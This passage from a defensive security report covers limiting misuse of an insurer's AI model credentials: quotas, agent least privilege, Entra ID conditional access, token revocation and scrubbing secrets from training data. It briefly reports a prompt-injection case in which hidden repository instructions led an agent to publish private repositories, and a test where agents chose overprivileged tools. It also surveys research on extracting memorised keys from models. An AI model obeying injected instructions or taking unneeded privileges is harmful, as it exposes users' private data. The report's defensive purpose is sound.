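| 5,000,000 | 300 times | £28,800 |

The insurer gains nothing from the larger quotas unless it expects a sudden surge in claims. However, a thief can exhaust a low quota more easily, and Foundry will then reject some of the summariser's own requests. For the insurer, a morning without summaries is probably better than a bill for tens of thousands of pounds. A hospital that used a model for urgent work might reasonably accept the risk of a large bill instead.

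The limit holds only if the thief cannot raise it. In Azure OpenAI, neither the OpenAI User role nor the OpenAI Contributor role has access to quotas. Editing quotas requires the Cognitive Services Contributor role and a separate role for viewing usage across the subscription. An application does not need both. Permission to deploy models also matters, because a thief who has it can change *p* by deploying a more expensive model.

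A quota protects against rapid misuse better than a budget does, because it applies to each request as it arrives. In Azure and Google Cloud, a budget sends a warning when spending passes a threshold but does not normally stop the service. AWS can also apply a restrictive policy automatically at that point. Both the warnings and the policy depend on cost data, which can arrive hours after the use. Jet Night's supplier ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, so a warning based on the next day's figures would have come too late to prevent the loss. Budget warnings are more useful against someone who stays below the quota for weeks.

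### Agents whose needs change from task to task

The summariser always does the same task, so it can have a fixed set of permissions. General-purpose agents are harder to restrict. An agent might read a file in one task, change code in the next and send an email in the third, and a single set of permissions that covers all three is too broad for each of them. Parkinson and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to least privilege.

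One example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The extra access is dangerous because an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads. In one reported case, instructions in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires changing code.

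When an AI agent starts with few permissions and a person must approve each addition, people soon stop reading the requests. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them, though some of those approvals were presumably right. Agents do not reliably limit their own privileges either. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose tools with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

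Earlier systems adjust permissions automatically. Progent, for example, narrows an agent's permissions by itself but widens them only with approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose going further with "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved in advance. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. When the agent plans its work, it sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose the option that uses less and return permissions early.

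The price depends partly on how powerful a permission is. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such rule says that an agent must never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If the agent has acquired a fraction *φ* of a forbidden combination, the price includes the multiplier

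*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*).

Suppose the insurer's archive agent opens a customer's claim, which is sensitive data. It has one of the three properties, so *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. It then reads a letter from a stranger, which might contain hidden instructions, and the multiplier rises to 3. If it asks for permission to send email, the system refuses outright. Giving back the permission to read claims does not reset the count, because the agent may still have the customer's details in its working context. Resetting it requires discarding that context and starting a new session.

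A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits, so the scheme does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. An agent influenced by an attacker could ignore the prices, but it could not exceed the budget or obtain the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they leave open how well agents would respond to prices. Someone also has to choose the weights and the forbidden combinations, and an owner who finds the limits annoying could approve a very large set at the start.

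The scheme would help more against misdirected agents than against stolen credentials. A thief who copied a borrowed credential would lose access when the loan ended. But the design assumes that the credential issuer has a record of every credential in use, and a thief with a forgotten Foundry API key would bypass the scheme entirely. Permission to call the model would normally be one of the baseline permissions an agent holds without borrowing, so the scheme would not limit a thief who only wanted to run up a bill.

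Until something like this is ready, the insurer can divide the work among several agents, each with its own identity and a fixed role that the insurer can check in advance. One agent could read claims but not send anything out, while another could send email but not read the archive. This is less convenient than using one agent for everything, and it works only if the first agent cannot freely pass what it has read to the second.

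## Conditional access for applications

Least privilege limits what the summariser's identity can do, but a thief who copies its client secret can still sign in from any computer. Conditional access restricts the circumstances in which an identity can sign in. A rule in Entra ID could let the summariser get a token only from the insurer's network, so a thief elsewhere couldn't get one even with the right secret.

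Suppose the insurer has moved the main copy of the summariser to a managed identity, but keeps a second copy in its own data centre in case the first fails. The second copy signs in to Entra ID under its own service principal, with a client secret.

### How Entra ID applies a rule

Microsoft describes conditional access rules as if-then statements. For a service principal, the "if" part names the application, the services it wants to reach, and a location or level of risk. The "then" part is always to block the request. A sign-in goes like this:

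1. The summariser, or a thief with its client secret, asks Entra ID for a token for Foundry.
2. Entra ID checks the secret.
3. It looks for rules that name this service principal and cover Foundry.
4. It compares the conditions in those rules with the address the request came from and the risk it has recorded for the service principal.
5. If the request meets the conditions of any rule, Entra ID refuses to issue a token and logs the reason. Otherwise it issues one, and Foundry checks the caller's roles as usual.

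When an employee's sign-in looks suspicious, Entra ID can require a second factor or a company-managed computer. An application can provide neither, so Entra ID can only block it. Microsoft also offers only blocking for AI agents, explaining similarly that no one is there to fix the problem. Entra ID must therefore either allow a suspicious request from the summariser or block it, which stops the summaries.

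Entra ID applies the rules when it issues a token. With most services, it never checks that token again, so a thief who copies one from the summariser's memory can use it from another country until it expires.

### A location rule for the summariser

The insurer's rule could read:

> The policy blocks the data-centre summariser's service principal from getting a token for any service unless the request comes from one of the data centre's two public addresses.

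Microsoft instructs administrators to block all locations and then exempt the permitted ones, and to apply the rule to all services, not just Foundry. Covering every service is sensible because a thief could otherwise use the same secret from anywhere to reach whatever else the service principal can access.

The rule offers less protection when other machines share the addresses it allows. In many companies, office computers and servers share one public address. If that were true of the insurer, malware on a developer's laptop in the office could present the stolen secret and pass the check. Giving the summariser an outgoing address that nothing else uses would be safer. The same problem arises in the cloud, where some hosting services send many customers' traffic from shared addresses.

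Before enforcing the rule, the insurer can run it in report-only mode. Entra ID then issues tokens as before but records in the sign-in log what the rule would have done. A few weeks of this, including a month-end, should reveal any legitimate use that the administrators have forgotten, such as a test server in another office. They should find out who is using an unfamiliar address before adding it to the list, since it could be a thief's.

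A mistake in an enforced rule may not cause a failure right away. The summariser keeps using its current token until the token expires, so the summaries might stop an hour after the administrator has left work.

### Rules based on risk

A risk-based rule doesn't require a list of addresses. Microsoft Entra ID Protection, a service that checks for signs of compromised identities, rates a service principal's risk as low, medium or high, and the administrator chooses which ratings trigger the block. The insurer could, for example, have Entra ID refuse the summariser's token requests from any address when its risk is high.

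This could catch a thief who sends requests from a permitted address, if something else about the theft looks suspicious. But it works only after Microsoft has noticed the suspicious activity. Thieves sometimes try a leaked credential within minutes, and a thief who signs in before the rating changes gets a token as usual.

False alarms are also more disruptive for applications than for people. An employee whom Entra ID wrongly considers risky can often clear the alert by authenticating again, whereas the summariser would stay blocked until an administrator had investigated. Blocking only at high risk seems a reasonable starting point for an application that people depend on. The insurer could run a second rule for medium risk in report-only mode to see how often it would have blocked access.

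### What the rules do not cover

Microsoft limits these rules to service principals of single-tenant applications, which an organisation registers in its own directory for its own use. The table shows how this limit affects the insurer.

| What someone uses to reach the model | Does a conditional access rule for workload identities apply? |
|---|---|
| The data-centre summariser's client secret or certificate | Yes, if the rule names its service principal directly |
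| The same secret, where the rule names only a group that contains the service principal | No |
| The managed identity of the main summariser | No |
| The service principal of a multitenant product bought from a software company | No |
| A Foundry API key | No |
| An access token that Entra ID has already issued | Only if the service continues to check the token |

The group exception is easy to miss because Entra ID lets an administrator add a service principal to a group and assign a rule to that group, but does not enforce the rule for the service principal. The insurer might believe for months that it had protected the summariser. A test sign-in from an address the rule forbids would show the mistake.

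Entra ID checks the rules when it issues a token, and a program that uses an API key bypasses them because it never requests one. The location rule therefore protects the model only if the insurer has also disabled API keys on the Foundry resource.

For managed identities, Microsoft suggests an access review, in which someone periodically checks whether an identity still needs its access. A review may remove unnecessary permissions, but it cannot block a thief's request as it arrives. Even so, it would be a mistake to keep a client secret instead of using a managed identity just so that a location rule applies, because a managed identity leaves no secret to steal. The location rule also would not stop an intruder who can request tokens on the application's own machine.

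The rules also cost extra, because a customer needs Workload Identities Premium licences to create or change them. If the licences lapse, Microsoft continues to enforce existing rules but does not let the customer change them. The insurer's rule would then still protect the summariser, but the insurer could not update it if the data centre's addresses changed.

### Cutting off a token before it expires

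Continuous access evaluation (CAE) deals with the token that Entra ID has already issued. Normally, a service checks a token's signature and expiry date by itself and never goes back to Entra ID, so it does not learn that an administrator has disabled the account. With CAE, Entra ID tells the service about such events. If the insurer disabled a stolen service principal, the sequence would be:

1. Entra ID notifies the service that the service principal is no longer active.
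2. The service rejects the next request that carries one of its tokens, although the token has not expired.
3. The thief's program returns to Entra ID for a new token.
4. Entra ID refuses, because the service principal is disabled.

The service can also keep its own copy of the location rules and check each request's IP address against them. A token copied from a permitted network then fails when used from outside the permitted networks.

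Continuous access evaluation does not appear to cover model calls. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* described the feature as limited to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and directory data. The feature supported applications that organisations had developed for their own use, but it did not support managed identities. Microsoft said it would add other services over time.

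By autumn 2026, there was little sign that Microsoft was extending continuous access evaluation (CAE) for workload identities to services other than Graph. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports on a Microsoft post of 26 August, which explains how to use the feature to revoke service principals' tokens immediately. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a short notice from early September, still gives the scope as single-tenant applications and Graph. Entra Diff's *Conditional Access*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists many changes for AI agents up to early November but none that extends CAE for workload identities to another service.

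A test by the German security company ERNW suggests the same. For *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Kerner obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found signs of CAE support in 33, or about 4.5%. The 33 included Graph, Exchange Online and Azure DevOps, but not Foundry or Azure OpenAI. However, the tokens belonged to users, not applications. The paper also does not list the other 707 services, so Kerner may not have tested the model services.

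The same paper measured how quickly Graph reacted. The table gives the results most relevant to applications, again from tests with a user account.

| Event | Time before Graph refused the token, in three tests |
|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 10, 10 and 20 seconds |
| Administrator disables the account | 20 seconds, 1 minute 50 seconds and 2 minutes |
| Microsoft rates the account as high risk | 2 minutes 40 seconds, 2 minutes 50 seconds and 5 minutes |
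| Someone uses the token outside the permitted network | Immediately, in all three |

Three tests are too few to establish typical times, but even the slowest result is much faster than waiting for a token to expire, which normally takes 60 to 90 minutes.

CAE applies only if the program requesting the token declares that it can handle a sudden refusal. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes this as a serious weakness for user accounts, because a thief who can request new tokens can ask for ones without CAE. The same reasoning should apply to a thief with a client secret. CAE is better suited to stopping someone who has copied a token from an application that uses CAE properly.

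Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects to cancel them when something goes wrong. In ERNW's test, only 7 of the 33 services issued such long tokens, but Graph was one of them, at about 24 hours. If nobody notices the theft and the thief avoids triggering a location rule, the victim is worse off than with an ordinary token because the thief has access for longer.

CAE and a risk-based rule work well together for an application that uses Graph. An administrator who suspects a theft can mark the service principal as compromised. CAE then causes Graph to reject its existing tokens, and the rule stops Entra ID from issuing new ones. Without the rule, a thief who had the client secret could sign in again.

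If the summariser collected claim documents from a mailbox through Graph, the insurer could cut off a thief's access to the mail within minutes. But the thief's separate token for Foundry would probably keep working until it expired. If Entra ID issued that token at 10:00 and the insurer disabled the service principal at 10:15, the thief could still call the model at 11:00, and possibly until 11:30.

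### The Commvault incident

A 2025 intrusion at Commvault, a backup software company, is a useful test of location rules, although it did not involve AI. Commvault's Metallic service runs in Azure and backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data. It reaches that data by signing in to each customer's directory as an application, so Commvault held credentials for many organisations.

According to Commvault's *Notice*, Microsoft began warning the company on 20 February 2025 about unauthorised activity by a state-backed group. Commvault concluded that the group might have accessed some of the credentials that customers' applications used to sign in to Microsoft 365. It found no unauthorised access to the backups it stored. Commvault linked only one software flaw to the incident, in its web server.

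The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)*, stating that the intruders had gained unauthorised access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments, but it too wrote only that they "may have accessed" the client secrets. CISA believed the activity might be part of a wider campaign against software companies whose cloud applications had default settings and excessive permissions.

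CISA advised customers to create a conditional access rule that allowed the application to sign in only from Commvault's published addresses. It noted that such rules worked only for single-tenant applications and required the extra licence. It also recommended replacing the secrets, reviewing the applications' permissions, and watching for new credentials on service principals and for sign-ins at unusual times.

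Customers could follow the main advice, writing the rule and replacing the secret, only if they had registered their own application for Commvault. CISA noted that only a limited number of customers controlled their secrets. The others depended on Commvault, which said it was rotating the credentials it managed.

How much the rule would have helped depends on where the intruders were when they used the secrets, which neither CISA nor Commvault disclosed. The analysis below is therefore based on how the rule works, not on findings from the investigation.

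If the intruders copied the secrets to their own computers and signed in from there, the rule would have blocked them. The blocked attempt would also have warned the customer, because a correct secret used from an unknown address has few innocent explanations. Renting a server in Azure would not have helped the intruders unless the customer had allowed much wider address ranges than Commvault used.

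If the intruders had sent their requests through a server they controlled inside Commvault's environment, the rule would have let them in, because both the secret and the address would have been correct. Commvault used the same address ranges for many customers, so a single compromised server might have passed all of their rules. Customers would then have had to rely on narrow permissions and on noticing unusual behaviour.

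In an intermediate case, the intruders obtained tokens from inside Commvault's environment and then used them elsewhere. The location rule alone would not have prevented this. With CAE, Graph could have rejected the tokens when they were used from the new address, but only if Commvault's software had requested the right kind of token.

Even in the worst case, the rule helps somewhat because it ties the secret to the supplier's network, so intruders who lose access to that network can no longer sign in. Without the rule, they could keep using the stolen secrets until somebody replaced them. CISA's advice was sound for customers who could follow it, but it protected them better against theft from Commvault than against someone operating inside Commvault.

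The insurer would face the same problem if it let a supplier of claims software call its model. A rule that allowed access only from the supplier's IP addresses would block most people who found the secret in a public repository, but not an intruder on the supplier's servers. The supplier's service principal should therefore still have permission for inference only.

### Network conditions in AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry

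AWS and Google Cloud can check a request's origin both when a program obtains a token and when it calls a model. The second check matters considerably if someone steals a short-lived credential.

In AWS, the condition is part of the permission policy. The insurer could forbid an IAM role from running Bedrock models unless the request comes from the data centre's addresses or a particular private network. AWS evaluates the policy on every request, including those made with temporary credentials, so a thief's first model call would fail if it used copied credentials from outside those networks. A condition on public addresses, unlike one on an AWS server's private address, can also protect software in the insurer's own data centre.

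Because Bedrock API keys are tied to an IAM identity, the same condition should cover them as well.

These policies need careful testing because one that lists only the data centre's public addresses can block legitimate work. Some AWS services make requests on a customer's behalf from AWS's own addresses, and traffic on a private connection does not show the application's public address.

Google Cloud's main equivalent is VPC Service Controls. A customer draws a boundary around its projects and lists the services to protect, which can include the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API. Google then refuses requests from outside the boundary, even if they carry a valid token, unless the customer has made an exception for the IP address or identity. VPC Service Controls also has a dry-run mode, much like Microsoft's report-only mode. Customers can separately restrict a Google API key to certain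 IP addresses.

Azure customers can get similar protection from the Foundry resource's network settings. The insurer could set the resource to accept model calls only from chosen addresses and private networks. The check applies whatever credential a request carries, so it also covers managed identities and API keys.

| Control | When the provider checks the address | Can a thief call the model with a token copied to an outside computer? | Does it cover API keys? |
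|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID conditional access | When it issues a token | Yes, until the token expires | No |
| Foundry network settings | On every request | No | Yes |
| Conditions in AWS policies | On every request | No | Yes, through the identity behind a Bedrock key |
| Google's VPC Service Controls | On every request | No | The customer can set an address restriction on the key |

Foundry's network settings are clearly the better choice for protecting the model alone. They need no list of service principals, and they close the gap that CAE leaves open. Conditional access is still useful because it protects every service that the summariser's secret can reach, including those with no network restrictions. An insurer that could manage only one of the two should probably start with the network settings. None of the four controls would stop an intruder who called the model from the summariser's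 own machine.

### Rules for AI agents' identities

Microsoft now offers a separate kind of identity for AI agents, managed through Entra Agent ID. The service is generally available, and since September 2026 Microsoft has been automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio to the new identities, according to Entra Diff. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management product, since May.

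The rules that apply to an agent depend on whose identity its token represents. If a claims handler asks an agent to search her email and it uses her permissions, the token represents her, and the rules for employees apply. An agent can also work under its own agent identity, for example when it runs overnight, or have its own user account and mailbox.

| How the agent signs in | Conditions available | Actions available |
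|---|---|---|
| On behalf of an employee | Those for the employee | Those for the employee, including multifactor authentication |
| Under its own agent identity | Assessed risk (preview) | Block |
| Through its own user account | Assessed risk, network and device (previews) | Block, or require a company-managed device |

Conditional access can restrict ordinary applications by location, but Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* shows that it cannot do this for agent identities. If the insurer gave its archive agent an agent identity, the insurer could block the agent when Microsoft considered it risky, but could not use conditional access to restrict it to a particular network.

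Network and device conditions for agents' user accounts are new. In January 2026, *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) listed both as unsupported. These conditions work only when the agent runs on a managed computer, which can be a cloud virtual machine. An agent that runs directly as a cloud service has no device to check, so a rule requiring a compliant device would block it permanently. Microsoft lets administrators exclude such agents from the rule.

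The most useful rule for now may be a list of approved agents. Microsoft suggests blocking every agent identity that an organisation has not approved, starting in report-only mode. Once enforced, the rule would prevent a new agent identity created at the insurer by an intruder or a well-meaning employee from getting tokens for the protected services. It would not detect whether someone had stolen the approved archive agent's credentials or misled the agent.

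Administrators can approve a whole class of agents by naming their blueprint, the template from which Entra ID creates them. The approval extends to agents created later, which saves work but lets anyone who can create agents from that blueprint add approved ones. Administrators can also label agents and write rules based on the labels.

A rule for all users does not cover agents' user accounts, and a rule for an agent identity does not cover the user account linked to it. If the insurer's archive agent had both an agent identity and a user account, blocking one would leave the other able to sign in. An agent that reaches a tool with an API key bypasses the rules, as the summariser would.

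Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft changed its documentation to require a separate Agent 365 licence for these rules, after months of describing the change as coming soon. Risk-based rules also need a more expensive edition of Entra ID. The insurer could therefore have to pay for one licence to protect the data-centre summariser and another to protect the archive agent.

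## Keeping credentials out of training data

Conditional access limits where a thief can use a stolen secret, while removing secrets from the data that a model trains on or searches eliminates one place where a thief might find them. Suppose the insurer plans to fine-tune a model on 5,000 old claims, each paired with a claims handler's summary. Some of the files contain passwords for repairers' websites, and one contains an API key that a developer emailed to a colleague.

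Discussions of credentials in training data often mix up four problems:

- A dataset contains secrets that still work. Anyone with a copy can search it for them without using a model at all.
- A model has memorised a secret and may repeat it to someone who has never seen the training data.
- An organisation's own documents contain secrets, and the organisation fine-tunes a model on them or lets a model search them.
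- A model has learned to write secrets straight into program code. The developer supplies the secret, so nothing leaks from the training data, but the finished program contains a credential that a thief could copy.

### Working secrets in Common Crawl

The best-known figures are for secrets in a public dataset. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. The edition holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. Truffle found 11,908 different secrets that still worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every thousand.

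Truffle's scanner, TruffleHog, looked for strings that resembled credentials and then tried each one with the service that had apparently issued it. Truffle counted only those the service accepted. The archive contains far more strings that look like secrets but failed this check or could not be checked.

Sixty-three percent of the working secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighbourhoods, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had used the same key on many clients' websites. Mailchimp keys, which give access to a company's email marketing, were the most common type. Developers had put nearly 1,500 of them in code that websites send to every visitor's browser.

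Truffle did not test whether any model could reproduce these secrets. Although the title of Leon's article mentions DeepSeek, Truffle scanned the public archive, not the data that DeepSeek selected from it. The study shows that models may have been trained on working credentials. The more immediate danger is that a thief could download the same archive and search it as Truffle did.

### Memorisation and how to measure it

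A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. Training makes the text in the dataset more probable, and the model sometimes learns a rare string well enough to complete it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence with a made-up social security number to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

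They also devised a way to measure the effect with planted test strings, which researchers call canaries:

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill in the digits at random.
2. Add the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times and train the model as usual.
3. Rank all the possible nine-digit numbers by how likely the model considers them, and find the position of the planted one.

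The result is a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the highest score is about 29.9. A planted number gets this score if it ranks first and about 19.9 if it ranks thousandth. Each extra point halves the number of guesses someone using the model's ranking would need to find the secret.

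Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret among possible alternatives, not the probability that the model will print it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted number ranked first out of a billion but began with 2, while the model's most likely first digit was 0. An ordinary user would probably not have seen the planted number, but someone who searched systematically could have found it.

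Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers' methods to extract it. Of the defences Carlini and colleagues compared, only differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, eliminated memorisation, and it made the model somewhat less accurate.

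### Experiments on extracting credentials

An attacker's ability to extract a credential from a model depends partly on what they already know. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) distinguishes discoverable memorisation, where a model reproduces a string when given the exact text that preceded it in training, from extractable memorisation, where the prompt can be any text. A high rate of discoverable memorisation may matter little if only the credential's owner has the preceding text.

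*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave five openly available code models the lines preceding a secret in real program files. It guided each model's output using the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations, and commercial services often hide these probabilities. *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* (Yang, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned six code models on files containing real credentials and personal details, then asked them to fill in the missing values.

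Two papers looked for leaked data using only the text that models returned. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen et al., 2026) gave GPT and DeepSeek models programming tasks that called for private data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang et al., 2026) fine-tuned three open models on 100 API keys from each of five providers and tried to recover the keys.

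| Experiment | Real credentials recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, five code models | 95 to 358 per model, from 1,200 files | 8% to 30% |
| Yang and colleagues, six fine-tuned models | 5 to 74 keys per model, out of 1,200 | 0.4% to 6% |
| Ge and colleagues, GPT models | An average of 8 secret keys per model, from 400 test cases | 2% |
| Ge and colleagues, DeepSeek models | An average of 6 secret keys per model, from 400 test cases | 1.5% |
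| Zhao and colleagues, three fine-tuned models | An average of 35 to 49 of each provider's 100 keys | 35% to 49% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Nie and colleagues had the surrounding code, and the type of key they recovered most often is used only for testing payments. Zhao and colleagues used small training sets in which all the code contained keys. Yang and colleagues also trained on files chosen for their sensitive contents but recovered far fewer keys, so extraction often fails even under favourable conditions.

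Zhao and colleagues also recovered a few keys from commercial models already in public use, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They found each key on GitHub, which suggests that the models had memorised it. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the keys still worked. They give examples but do not report how often the models reveal keys.

Models also generate fake keys that look real. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, about a quarter of the plausible Google keys but only about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. A thief would have to try many fake keys to find a working one.

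Ge and colleagues also used GitHub to confirm their findings. When a key is still on GitHub, a thief can find it there more easily than by prompting a model. Memorisation matters more when the original is gone or was never public, as with the insurer's claims.

### Secrets in fine-tuning data

Careless cleaning of training data can make memorisation worse. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at OpenAI in which the researchers fine-tuned models on examples with planted four-digit codes. Each example paired an input with the answer the model should learn to give. The answer always contained the code, but the researchers either left it in the input or redacted it.

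With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible exposure is 13.29. When an OpenAI model could see the codes in the input, its median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after each example had appeared 64 times. With the codes redacted from the input, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances. The model learns to copy codes it can see, but has to memorise redacted ones to give the right answer.

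The insurer's data has the same structure. Suppose a repairer's letter gives a four-digit PIN for viewing photographs, and the claims handler repeats it in the summary. If the insurer cleans the letters but not the summaries, it trains the model to recall the PIN. Cleaning neither would be better than cleaning only the letters, and cleaning both would be much better.

A test with planted strings can also give false reassurance. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the planted codes appeared four times, but the median rose to the maximum when the data also included codes that appeared more often. They recommend varying the test and checking the results with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by a different one.

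Repetition usually increases memorisation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models were much more likely to memorise frequent snippets than rare ones. Removing duplicate claims before training is therefore an easy precaution, although it does not protect a secret that appears once.

The insurer should repeat its tests whenever it changes how it prepares the data. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, a study of the open OLMo models and their training data, found that a single such change could increase one disclosure risk while reducing another.

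### Secrets in documents that a model searches

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, so the model can repeat text it has not memorised. If the insurer's archive agent finds a letter containing a password, it can repeat the password exactly the first time someone asks.

One defence is to check that the user has permission to read each document in the search results before it reaches the model. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), such checks eliminated leaks between customers in one company's system with little overhead. But they cannot stop a model from revealing what it learned in fine-tuning, because that information is already in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They also do not help when a claims handler has permission to read a letter but does not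 need the password in it.

A secret is easier to remove from a retrieval system than from a fine-tuned model. The insurer can delete the password from the document and the search index, and the next answer will not include it. With a fine-tuned model, the insurer would have to clean the data and train the model again. This is a good reason to use retrieval instead of fine-tuning for documents that might contain secrets.

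With agents, credentials can also end up in places that a scan of the claims archive would miss. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that developers may write credentials into an agent's plain-language instructions, and that a program's printed output can carry them into the text the model reads. Existing detectors look mainly for strings in program code and do not cover these routes. The insurer should also scan the agent's instructions and stored conversations.

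### A cleaning pipeline

For the 5,000 claims, the insurer could proceed as follows:

1. A scanner searches the letters and summaries for known patterns. Google API keys, for example, all begin with the same four letters.
2. The scanner also looks for strings that seem random, which may be secrets in a format it does not recognise.
3. A person or a language model reads the text around each result and discards obvious mistakes.
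4. Staff check whether the remaining secrets still work, and have the working ones invalidated.
5. A program replaces each secret with a label such as "[password removed]" everywhere it appears, including the summaries.
6. A different scanner searches the cleaned data.

The usual measure of randomness in step 2 is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the string that each different character makes up. A string of identical letters scores 0. Yang and colleagues kept possible keys only if they scored above 3. An eight-character password can never score more than 3, so the same threshold would miss every password of that length, however random.

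The table shows how the first two checks might treat five items in the claims.

| Text in the claims data | Pattern check | Randomness check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working Google API key in an email | Match | High | Correctly found |
| A sample key copied from a software manual | Match | High | False positive |
| A checksum, a string used to detect changes to a photograph | No match | High | False positive |
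| A key that ends in a hyphen | May not match | High | Found, but perhaps with a lower warning level |
| "The portal password is Bluebell7" | No match | Low, about 2.4 | Missed |

The hyphen example reflects a real weakness. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested whether scanners still recognised credentials when the text around them changed. Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.7% of credentials in ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Another scanner, Gitleaks, missed most types of credential when certain characters followed them. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognised the fewest types. Because the scanners fail in different ways, using a different scanner in step 6 is more useful than rerunning the first.

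False positives are at least as troublesome. Yang and colleagues ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, on 1,000 program files and got 38,230 matches. Apart from email addresses, fewer than 10% of the sampled matches were correct. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search for secrets in people's conversations with a chatbot. Pattern matching flagged 1,380 conversations, a trained classifier reduced these to 209, and manual inspection found real secrets in 111.

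Suppose the insurer's claims contain 40 secrets. The first two checks flag 600 strings, including 34 of the 40, so about 6% of the flagged strings are real secrets. A reviewer then cuts the list to 50 strings, of which 31 are real secrets.

| | After the automatic checks | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Strings on the list | 600 | 50 |
| Real secrets on the list | 34 | 31 |
| False positives | 566 | 19 |
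| Real secrets missed | 6 | 9 |

The review makes the list short enough to investigate in a day or so, but misses three more secrets. The insurer could use both lists. Staff would investigate only the 50 strings on the shorter list, while the program replaced everything on the longer list except strings that the model needs, such as claim numbers. Six unidentified secrets would remain in the data.

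### Checking a secret safely

TruffleHog tests a secret by signing in with it, which is delicate when the credential belongs to someone else. For its own secrets, the insurer can often look up the credential in its directory without using it, or send a harmless request that only returns the caller's identity. If it finds a repairer's password, it should tell the repairer about the leak and not sign in with the password.

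Staff should also avoid pasting a secret into a website or an outside AI model to identify it, because that creates another copy. If a language model does the review in step 3, the scanner can first mask most of the string and leave the surrounding text readable.

The insurer should replace every secret it finds, even those that fail a test sign-in, and use the test only to decide which to replace first. A working secret can fail because it belongs to an internal system that the scanner cannot reach, or because a location rule blocks the scanner's address.

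Yang and colleagues suggest adding realistic fake keys to training data so that models memorise those instead of real ones. They did not test the idea, and it could backfire. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding frequently repeated fake secrets made the model memorise the rarer ones more strongly, so a plain label is safer than a realistic fake key.

### Why deletion is not enough

When the insurer deletes the API key from its training data, the key remains in the original email, in backups and perhaps in a model already trained on it. Researchers have developed methods for removing the effect of particular text from a trained model, but the insurer could not apply them to other people's copies of the model.

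Even if the owners of all 1,871 subdomains had removed the Walk Score key from their pages, it would still have been in the December archive and every copy of that archive. Invalidating the key once, at Walk Score, would make every copy of the key useless.

Truffle could not realistically explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, many of whom would have taken its emails for spam, so it contacted the companies whose customers were most affected. Those companies rotated or revoked several thousand keys.

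The insurer should therefore immediately invalidate any working secret it finds, without waiting for the cleaning to finish. Cleaning is still worthwhile afterwards, because an old password can reveal how its owner chooses new ones, and the scanner may have wrongly marked some other secret as no longer working.

### Models that suggest hard-coded secrets

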